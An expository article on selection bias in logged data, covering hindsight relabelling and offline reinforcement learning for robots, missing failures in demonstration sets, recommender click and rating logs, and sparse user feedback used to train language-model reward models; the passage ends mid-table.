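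The kind of failure also mattered. With equal numbers of failures for each task, the average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 for the altered demonstrations and 0.014 for failures from the robot's own fresh attempts. Xu and colleagues argue that if a dataset shows only one action in each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without learning what other actions would do. Some of the optimism may therefore come from a lack of alternatives to compare, in which case keeping every failure that occurred would not fully remove it. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its world model on both deliberately disturbed simulations and failures by partly trained policies.

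*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. Its world model still generated realistic failures, such as missed grasps and arms that stopped short of the target, even though its final training used only successful demonstrations. The model may have learned about failures in its earlier training. A model can also generate some failures and still predict success too often, which is what Xu and colleagues measured.

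### Goals chosen after the fact

A learning algorithm can create the same bias from a complete log. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay in 2017. It estimates values from attempts relabelled with goals that the robot actually reached, and is very useful when successes are rare. The learner typically trains on four or eight replacement goals for each original goal.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the result as survivorship bias. If a random event can stop the robot from reaching a goal, the algorithm picks that goal as a replacement only from attempts in which the event didn't happen. They prove that

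P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | ·) is the chance that the algorithm will pick g as the goal. This is the earlier transition formula, with the chance of picking the goal in place of the chance of recording the episode. For a goal at the far end of the shortcut, the relabelled examples contain only safe crossings.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, built an extreme case by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. With 100 places, the action reaches any particular goal 1 percent of the time. But relabelling treats wherever the agent landed as its goal, so every jump counts as a success. The learner therefore overestimates the action's value for every goal and always chooses it. They also proved that relabelling causes no bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable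 from every starting point, which may explain why relabelling works well on many robot tasks.

The correction in *USHER* weights each transition to cancel the unwanted factor. A simple inverse weight would fail for crashes, because a goal beyond the shortcut is never picked after one, and no weight can restore an example that isn't there. The method therefore mixes in goals drawn at random from all possible goals, whatever happened in the attempt. The weight is:

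W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

where α is the share of random goals. In the shortcut example with α at one half, crashes make up 5 percent of the mixed examples and get a weight of 2, while crossings make up 95 percent and get a weight of about 0.95. The weighted shares are 10 and 90 percent, which are the true probabilities. This works because the crashed attempts are still in the robot's memory, and the bias came only from how the algorithm chose goals. If the crashes had never reached the log, random goals would not bring them back.

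In the experiments, robots trained with ordinary relabelling ran red lights, while those trained with *USHER* waited. In a simulated throwing task with a 50 percent chance of wind, ordinary relabelling succeeded 55 percent of the time and *USHER* 75 percent. A physical robot whose shorter path was sometimes blocked reached 4 of 10 goals with ordinary relabelling and 6 of 10 with *USHER*, too few trials to be conclusive. The two methods did equally well on deterministic tasks, as expected from the theory, but *USHER* needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

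*Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which Bai and colleagues first published online in 2021, presented an earlier correction. Deng and colleagues describe the correction as inverse probability weighting of the rewards for relabelled goals. It outperformed several other methods on robot tasks, but Schramm and colleagues argue that its derivation is wrong because it assumes that the relabelled goal carries no information about the next state, although the algorithm picks the goal from what happened afterwards.

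Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found a related bias in tasks where a fall or collision ends the episode. The method they studied trains on situations sampled from the robot's future, with nearer ones more likely. Nothing can be sampled after a fall, so the method uses only the steps before it and gives this short future the same total weight as a long one. With their discount factor of 0.99, ten steps before a fall should carry a total weight of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.1, instead of 1, so the method overweights them roughly tenfold. As a result, an action that reaches the goal and then tips the robot over can look as good as one that keeps it standing.

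Li and colleagues restore the missing weight in training and add a term to each action's score that reflects how long the robot is likely to survive after taking it. The only information they need about a failure is that it ended the episode. In nine of 12 simulated tasks, the corrected robots spent much more time at their goals than the uncorrected ones, and in the other three they spent at least about as much.

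## What do sets of demonstrations leave out?

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, made so that a robot or other system can copy it. Often a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the commands. For driving, people drive cars fitted with cameras and other sensors. Large collections contain demonstrations by people of very different ability. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) mentions one robot dataset with 54 contributors and another with six types of demonstrator.

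Many of these sets contain few failures. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, real attempts use up time, equipment and human effort, and a failure may break an object or leave the robot unable to continue. An operator who drops the mug may reset the scene and record another attempt. A reviewer may later delete recordings of attempts that failed, ran too long or looked clumsy.

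Deleting failures is a reasonable precaution when the learner copies every action it is given. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata explain in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) that failed attempts follow a different pattern of actions from successful ones, so adding them can destabilise training. Some systems filter out failures automatically. In *Self-evolved Imitation Learning in Simulated World* (Ye, Cen and colleagues, 2025), a robot policy practises in a simulator, and only its successes can join the training set, with preference for those least like the expert's. Starting with eight expert demonstrations per task, this method raised the success rate on a set of long tasks from 63 to 75 percent.

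### Recoveries and warnings

Discarding failures does not affect a learner that imitates successes, but re-recording clumsy attempts also discards some successes. Suppose an operator makes 100 attempts. Sixty go smoothly, 20 include a slip that the operator corrects, and 20 include a slip that ruins the attempt. A set of all 80 successes includes 20 examples of recovering from a slip. If the operator re-records every attempt that looks clumsy, the set has none, even though 40 percent of attempts included a slip.

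The trained robot will also make errors. If it has a 1 percent chance of straying from the demonstrated path at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of straying at least once in 100 steps. It is then in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where it is more likely to make another error. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, found this pattern in the failures its researchers inspected. Small deviations led to failed recovery attempts, even when the robot had seen the starting scene in training.

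The set also lacks evidence of what to avoid. Even with the 20 recoveries included, every slip in it ends well, so slips look harmless, as wet floors did in the delivery robot's log.

### What takeovers hide

In supervised practice, a person watches the system and takes control when something looks wrong. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving test car brakes to avoid a collision. The log then contains a sudden stop but no collision. As with a refused loan, stepping in prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened otherwise.

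Suppose a car follows other vehicles too closely on 100 trips. The safety driver takes over on 20 of them, preventing a crash on five. The log shows no crashes. A learner that ignores who was driving will estimate the crash rate at zero, while one that counts every takeover as a crash will estimate it at 20 percent. The true rate without a safety driver is 5 percent, but no learner can determine that from the log.

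Takeovers supply some of the recoveries that smooth demonstrations lack. But they begin where the person chose to step in, so they include few examples of situations the person judged safe or noticed too late.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Selection can also help a learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took logs of simulated robots and replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of the learners still behaved well, and some did better than with the true rewards.

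The table gives scores for one algorithm, ATAC, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling over. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner whose episodes never end early.

| Log | Behaviour policy | Plain imitation | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
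| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The explanation begins with pessimism, the penalty that many algorithms put on actions with little or no support in the log. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the logged reward, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the log

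They call the resulting tendency a survival instinct. It involves looking ahead, because a familiar action can lead to a state for which the log records no next action. Plain imitation does not look ahead in this way.

Whether this tendency is useful depends on the log. A log has a positive data bias if policies that stay within it also do well under the true reward. The bias is measured over all policies that stay within the log and are nearly the best for some wrong reward in a given class. If the worst of these policies falls short of the best possible true return by about ε, the log is 1/ε-positively biased. When ε is zero, the bias is infinite, and any reward in the class can be used in place of the true one.

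One common source is length bias, where longer episodes come closer to the best possible performance. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so it stayed upright longer in the long episodes. In the log from the mediocre policy, the score was almost proportional to the length. The logged episodes lasted 457 steps on average, but the learner trained with zero rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

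The researchers had also edited the hopper logs before training on wrong rewards. They deleted the final step of every episode that ended in a fall, because otherwise the robot could have stayed within the log by falling. They kept the earlier steps, so the log of each of these episodes ended with the robot tipping over, which gave a pessimistic learner a reason to avoid tipping. The robot with the shortcut had no such warning, because its log left out every trip that crashed.

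The effect weakens or disappears in several circumstances:

- **No difference in length.** All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so staying within the log says nothing about speed. With the mixed log in the table, wrong rewards gave worse results than plain imitation.
- **Varied behaviour.** A log from many policies offers more ways to stay within it, including bad ones. More diverse data can therefore make a learner more dependent on correct rewards.
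- **Too little pessimism.** On one log of a two-legged walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards.

The rules for recording episodes also matter. The researchers tested 15 robot-arm tasks, ending each episode when the arm reached its goal and marking that state as final. The learner then treated success as lasting forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83 to 92 percent of the time with wrong rewards, compared with 58 percent for plain imitation. On a drawer-opening task, it succeeded 35 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for imitation. In the original version of these tasks, successes and failures have the same length, and there is generally no positive bias.

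These experiments probably overstate what a developer could achieve without a correct reward. For each wrong reward, the researchers chose the algorithm's settings by how well the robot did at the real task, which requires knowing the real task's score. A log can also be biased against the behaviour its user wants, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward would not then produce that behaviour.

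Researchers also deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC then stayed within the safety limit on about half of the 16 datasets, but exceeded it almost sixfold on one. Removing unsafe examples therefore does not reliably teach a system to avoid unsafe actions.

### Putting failures back

Miyamoto and colleagues tested the opposite approach on a simulated arm that lifts a cube. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by remote control and trained two learners on different selections. One was a standard imitation method, trained without labels separating failures from successes. The other gives each demonstration its own small set of adjustable numbers, which change which parts of the input the network attends to. Training makes the attention patterns for successes differ from those for failures. At run time, the system finds the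 successful demonstration whose first image most resembles the current scene and uses its numbers.

| Training set | Standard method | Method that separates failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 50 successes and 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 50 successes and 10 failures of middling similarity | 76.0% | 78.6% |
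| 50 successes and the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Adding all the failures made almost no difference to the standard method. The other method improved by 3.6 points, and by slightly more with only the ten failures most like successes. Those ten may be near misses, which differ from a success only in the detail that matters. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one simulated task and five training runs per entry. The standard deviation across runs was 2 to 7 points, so the gap between 79.4 and 78.6 percent means little.

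Labeling demonstrations as successes or failures may not be enough for a robot to learn from the failures. *LEAF* added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each training instruction and then asked the robot for success. The robots learned little about avoiding or recovering from failure. Training on failures also left less time for successes, because the total amount of training was fixed. *CARF* (2026) and *Failing Forward* (2026) use failures more directly, by steering the policy away from the actions in them. *CARF* concentrates on near misses.

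### Labelling actions instead of episodes

A failed episode can contain many good actions, and a successful one can contain mistakes. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, therefore label each action by its advantage, which is how much it improved the expected outcome. People first mark whole episodes as successes or failures. A network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. In the simplest case:

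advantage = predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after

Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 40 more steps to fold a shirt. If it predicts 25 after the next 10 steps, the advantage is 40 − 10 − 25 = 5. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those steps and the prediction rises to 60, the advantage is −30, even if the robot later folds it.

Actions above a threshold are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all of them, and in use it is instructed to act as in the positive examples. By contrast, methods that weight actions by their advantage give many poor actions so little weight that training resembles imitation of a filtered set.

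With data from the robots' own practice, the method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on varied laundry and espresso making, and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, after two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, a robot folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97 percent of the time. These gains include the benefit of extra practice, so they don't measure the value of keeping poor actions on its own. A comparison on simpler laundry comes closer, because the methods used the same data. There, advantage weighting reached a reasonable success rate but completed far fewer items per hour.

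When a human takes over, Amin and colleagues label every corrective action positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well. They acknowledge, however, that interventions are disruptive and that even experts vary in quality. If a rescued episode counts as a success, the network may also learn to predict that the situation just before the takeover will usually end well, even though that depends on a person being ready to step in.

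### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Instead of trusting all demonstrators equally, a learner can estimate how good each one is. Beliaev and colleagues do this without any skill ratings, using only the record of who gave which demonstration. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, they assume that demonstrator i acts according to

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / number of actions

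where π* is the best policy and ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. At 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy, and at 0 the choice is completely random. Skill can vary between states, so the learner can copy one person's dishwashing and another's vacuuming. It estimates the best policy and everyone's skill together, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely.

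The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames, with an average gain of 7 percent in final reward. But different combinations of policy and skill can produce the same actions. Suppose a demonstrator chooses left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. The demonstrator may be perfect, and the best policy may mix the two in those proportions. Or the best policy may always go left, and the demonstrator may have a skill of 0.6, following that policy 60 percent of the time and otherwise choosing at random (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8). Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the best policy if it knows which skills each state requires and if those requirements overlap suitably between states.

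The model also assumes that mistakes are random, so a bad habit shared by all the demonstrators will look like part of the best policy. A novice who succeeds in five of 50 attempts and submits only those five may look as skilled as an expert who succeeds every time.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It is one way for a system to form learned preferences. A common version assumes that people choose better paths more often, with

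P(path) ∝ exp(R(path))

where R is the reward for the whole path. If a path's recording propensity is k, the learner sees it with probability proportional to exp(R) × k, which equals exp(R + ln k). A learner that ignores selection will therefore infer a reward of R + ln k, up to a constant. It will mistake a reviewer's habits for the demonstrators' wishes.

For example, suppose people make 100 trips carrying coffee from a counter to a table. They reach over a laptop on 50 trips and go round it on the other 50, because they don't mind which. A reviewer keeps 40 of the detours but only 4 of the direct trips, because an arm over the laptop blocks the camera. The remaining data has ten detours for every direct trip, so the learner infers a reward gap of ln 10, or about 2.3, although the true gap is zero. If the reviewer deletes all the direct trips, no finite gap fits best, and the learner will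 make the penalty for reaching over the laptop as large as its settings allow.

Now suppose someone receives only 40 clips, all showing detours. The demonstrators may have avoided the laptop for fear of spilling coffee on it. A reviewer may have deleted the direct trips. Or a chair outside the picture may have blocked the direct route, leaving the demonstrators no choice. The clips fit all three explanations, but they are evidence of a wish to protect the laptop only if the demonstrators could have taken either route and the reviewer did not favour detours. A robot will waste time if it wrongly infers this wish and may ruin a laptop if it wrongly dismisses it.

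Adding failed demonstrations to successful ones can make the inferred reward less ambiguous, as Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson showed in 2016 work cited by Miyamoto and colleagues. A clip of coffee spilling on the laptop, marked as a failure, would be evidence that people want to avoid spills there. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a humanoid robot from a single video of a person failing. The robot copies the usable movement before the failure, and a model trained on images and text estimates what the person was trying to achieve. Because the video never shows the intended result, the estimate relies on what the model has already learned about similar tasks.

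## What can recommender logs say about what people want?

Recommender logs have the same limitation as the clips of people carrying coffee, because people can choose only from what the site shows them. The system selects which items to show and where to put them, and the user then chooses which of these to click, rate or finish.

### What a missing click means

Many systems learn from clicks and treat an item without a click as one the user did not want. But three things have to happen before a click:

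P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(chosen, if noticed)

Suppose a site shows a documentary to 5 percent of its users, half of them notice it, and 40 percent of those who notice it click. So 1 percent of all users click on it. The site also shows a comedy at the top of everyone's page, where everyone notices it and 10 percent click. The comedy gets ten times as many clicks, though users who notice it are only a quarter as likely to click as those who notice the documentary.

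The gap in what users see is usually called exposure bias, and the effect of an item's place on the page is called position bias. As Wu and colleagues point out, position bias makes the question "would this user click on this film if the site showed it?" ambiguous, because the answer may be yes at the top of the page and no at the bottom. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the effect seen in earlier click data by giving position n a weight of n^−0.8. In their model, users pick the item with the highest product of weight and appeal, so an item in tenth place must be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to be picked.

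A ratings log records the outcome, the user's opinion, only when the user decides to rate. With clicks, the user's decision is itself the outcome, so Chaney and colleagues argue that a system should try to predict it rather than correct for it. The system still needs to correct for the site's influence on the click.

### Chosen songs and random songs

Marlin and colleagues measured the combined effect of both selections on Yahoo!'s internet radio service, LaunchCast. For three weeks in 2006, listeners in the United States could follow a link to the study. Each participant rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each, on a scale of one to five stars. The researchers then looked up the ratings the same people had already given to songs on the list while using the radio.

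Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. People choosing better songs doesn't fully explain the gap, because ratings of individual songs also differed between the two sets. The study doesn't seem to have made people harsher either, since in about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both by choice and as a random song, and the two ratings agreed well.

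The researchers used data from 400 of the participants to estimate the recording propensity for each number of stars. They had also asked listeners how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. The table compares the two results, assuming the five opinions roughly match the five stars.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Chance that the log contains the rating |
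|---|---|---|
| Hate (one star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (two stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (three stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (four stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (five stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be logged as a one-star opinion. If listeners' true opinions were spread evenly from one to five stars, 66 percent of the logged ratings would be five stars, and the average would be 4.4 instead of 3.

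The two columns seem inconsistent about hated songs. Most listeners said they rate these songs very often, but the log has hardly any ratings of them. This is probably because the question was about songs people hear. LaunchCast used each listener's ratings to choose what to play, so people seldom heard songs they hated. If the survey answers are accurate, one-star ratings are scarce mostly because of how the system selected songs.

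The low figure for neutral songs in the survey reflects listeners' choices about what to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, explain that listeners could influence which songs came up only by rating them. They therefore had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated, but little reason to rate the rest. The researchers expect the pattern to differ on other sites, depending on what users gain by rating. On YouTube, about 90 percent of ratings were the maximum.

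The usual accuracy test, which trains a model on part of the log and tests it on the rest, would not reveal the problem. If every logged rating is five stars, as in the extreme case of the film site, a model that predicts five stars for everything will get a perfect score, even if every unrated film deserves one star. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, therefore tested models on the randomly chosen songs. A recommender has to find things the user has not yet rated, and random songs represent those better.

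A smaller dataset of coat ratings shows a similar gap. Online workers rated coats they had picked themselves and 16 coats picked at random. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes the two rating distributions as completely different.

People's choices also concentrate on a few items. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) measured this in the Yahoo! data on a scale where 0 means that every song has the same number of ratings and 1 is the greatest possible inequality. Ratings of songs that users chose scored 0.56, while ratings of songs picked at random scored 0.08. Huang (2024), in *Learning Recommender Systems from Biased User Interactions*, says that this popularity bias changes over time because films and news stories get a burst of attention soon after release.

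The Yahoo! study randomized only the choice of songs. The participants were volunteers, and every song on the list already had at least 500 ratings, so the study provides little evidence about obscure music or people who ignore invitations to take part.

### Models trained on their own recommendations

When a site retrains its recommender on new clicks, the training data depends on what the recommender showed earlier. Suppose a site tries out two films that would each please half of all viewers. By chance, six of the first ten viewers like film A and four of the first ten like film B, so the site starts recommending only A. After 1,000 more viewings, A's approval rate has fallen from 60 percent to about 50 percent. This is still higher than B's 40 percent, so the site keeps recommending only A. Its underestimate of B is never corrected, because nobody is watching B.

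Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 users who each chose one item per round, while ten new items arrived every round. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal recommendations based on each user's true tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. The researchers repeated each simulation ten times.

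The similarity of two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 25 in common would score 25/75, or one third. With a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. With retraining, all four recommenders made similar users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

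Tastes in the simulation never changed, but an analyst with only the log would see people's choices converging and might wrongly conclude that their tastes were converging too.

*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) objects that the result depends on how Chaney and colleagues paired users. They matched each user with the person the recommender rated as most similar, and these pairs changed with every retraining. Matching people by their true preferences, which is also reasonable, changed which recommenders appeared to make users more alike. However, Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and all four recommenders still made them more alike than the ideal system did. The claim that recommenders make users in general more alike therefore looks better supported than the claim about similar users.

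The loop affects testing as well as training. When developers use one recommender's log to compare new recommenders, the comparison favours those similar to the original, because the log has more data on the items they would suggest.

### Users who leave

People who dislike a service tend to stop using it, and the log then has no new data from them. Suppose a site has 500 satisfied users, of whom 2 percent leave each month, and 500 dissatisfied users, of whom 20 percent leave each month. After six months, about 443 satisfied and 131 dissatisfied users remain. The share of satisfied users has risen from 50 to 77 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the site then retrains its recommender on recent data, the recommender will fit the tastes of those who stayed, which may drive out more of the dissatisfied users.

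Engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or scroll, may not show that users are about to leave. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a website to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side gets some benefit from each item for a while and then has had enough. But after each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries on to the next one, whatever the thoughtful side wants. This gives:

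average session length = L + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = L × (v − W) − W × p / (1 − p)

Here L is the average number of items before the thoughtful side has had enough, v is the average value of each of those items, and W is the value of what the user could have done instead. The second term in each formula is the time spent on the site after that point. For example, if L is 10, v is 1.5 and W is 1, making the content harder to put down has these effects:

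| Probability of carrying on by impulse | Average session length | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |

If the probability rises any further, visits do the user more harm than good on average, and the user's thoughtful side stops going to the site. Engagement would rise steadily and then fall to zero.

Better content can produce the same rise. If p is zero and the user's interest lasts for 15 items instead of 10, sessions also average 15 items, but the net benefit is 7.5. The site therefore can't tell from session length alone whether it has made its users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some engaging content is good for users. But their model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones, and they did not measure the sudden departure it predicts.

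### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences on Twitter, now X. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

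Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets first. A system that learned preferences from time spent would therefore rank the algorithm clearly higher, including for politics.

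The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The top ten contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's ten, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about as common in both sets. Following stated preferences might show people more of what they already agree with, although a larger pool of tweets could give a different result.

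### Users who act for the log

People may also change their behavior because they know the system learns from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. The 657 participants in the final sample listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some of them that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information.

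Participants in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music or in people's tastes are unlikely to explain the gap. The group told about listening time also rated about three fewer songs than the group told nothing, even though its instructions didn't mention likes. This suggests that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

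In a separate comparison, the researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs on average and skipped more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the system faster.

When asked about real platforms, about 47 percent of participants described similar behaviour. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. Another sometimes didn't give a thumbs-up to a song they liked, because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists.

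These two habits damage the log differently. The withheld rating is missing, which makes it a case of selective recording, and other people's ratings might make up for it. The false thumbs-up is recorded with the wrong value, so correcting for missing data would not fix it. Both habits also make it harder to compare algorithms. If likes go up after a site changes its recommendations, users may be enjoying the new ones or trying harder to get rid of them.

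Participants in the experiment were told what the algorithm tracked, which real sites rarely disclose. It is unclear how accurately users work this out for themselves, and whether doing so affects more serious choices, such as those about news or jobs.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. On this view, survey answers are less reliable because people give up nothing by answering. Someone may say in a survey that they want more documentaries and then watch sitcoms every evening, and it isn't obvious that the survey answer better reflects what they want.

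Surveys also have selection effects. Milli and colleagues could include only people willing to install a browser extension. Their participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national election study (53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent) and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about roughly 20 tweets may also have tired them. A log, by contrast, covers everyone who still uses the service.

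Some of the evidence above supports this view. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, better content leads to longer sessions when nobody acts on impulse. In the music experiment, telling people what the algorithm tracked had a large effect on likes but no significant effect on average listening time. A click takes almost no effort, while listening to a bad song takes up time, so people may be less willing to fake listening. But giving something up for an action does not show that the person wanted it on reflection, since the guest who ate the chips also lost some appetite and perhaps regretted eating them.

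Surveys and logs can partly fill each other's gaps. A survey can cover randomly chosen items, as the Yahoo! study did, which removes the selection of items but not the selection of people. A log covers many more people, but only the items that the site showed them. Milli and colleagues note that sites rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target for ranking. An earlier method of theirs uses passive engagement only as far as it is consistent with what users say they want and helps to predict it. A site using such a method would need survey answers from only some of its users to decide which kinds of behaviour to learn from.

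## What do user ratings and shared conversations teach a language model?

Chatbot users can give their opinion more directly than people who click on films. They can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers side by side, or explain what was wrong in their next message. Developers use all three kinds of feedback to train language models. But most users give no feedback, and those who do may be more or less satisfied than the rest.

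### How a click becomes a reward

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected feedback from users in 2023. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking one opened a comment box. A user who asked for a second answer could say whether it was better than the first, worse or the same.

Developers typically train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict such judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores serve as value estimates and as learned preferences, so a biased set of ratings can distort both at once. For side-by-side choices, the usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

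P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is an answer's reward. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that 73 percent of people prefer the better answer.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the hearts that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers counted all messages without a heart as negative examples, including those that readers liked. They also raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent of the training data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message, so it does not change how the kinds rank. Messages of a kind that people appreciate but seldom react to will still rank low. The researchers found that their reward model sometimes penalised refusals even when refusing was right.

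Other kinds of feedback are scarce too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations with the coding assistant Cider Chat. Written praise made up only 1.25 percent of user messages in the chat logs used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because satisfied users often leave without saying so.

Low response rates cause bias only when they are uneven. *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that some types of users give feedback more often than others, and that people who do some kinds of work may be more critical. The study therefore also used a language model to judge whether each conversation had completed the user's task.

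### Why more ratings don't settle the question

Suppose 10,000 conversations produce 300 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, and everyone who rates is honest. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly:

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who rate | Share of dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 75% | 4% | 12% |

In general,

share of conversations with a thumbs-up = q × r₊

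share of conversations with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × r₋

where q is the true share of satisfied users, and r₊ and r₋ are the recording propensities of satisfied and dissatisfied users. There are two equations and three unknowns, so more conversations would not settle q. The counts in the example rule out only a q below 3 percent or above 97 percent. As with other data missing not at random, the missing fact has to come from outside the log.

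Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how large the errors can be. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and treated a score of at least 7 as a satisfied user. By this measure, 62.5 percent of users were satisfied. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics, dropped the 49 percent of answers that fitted none, and then simulated honest users who did not always rate. In each topic, between 2 and 12 percent of satisfied users left a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor drawn at random between 1 and a fixed limit.

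The table shows how far several estimates were from the true 62.5 percent, in percentage points.

| Limit on the factor | Plain average of ratings | Reweighting by topic | Model with unknown response rates | Same model with prior knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
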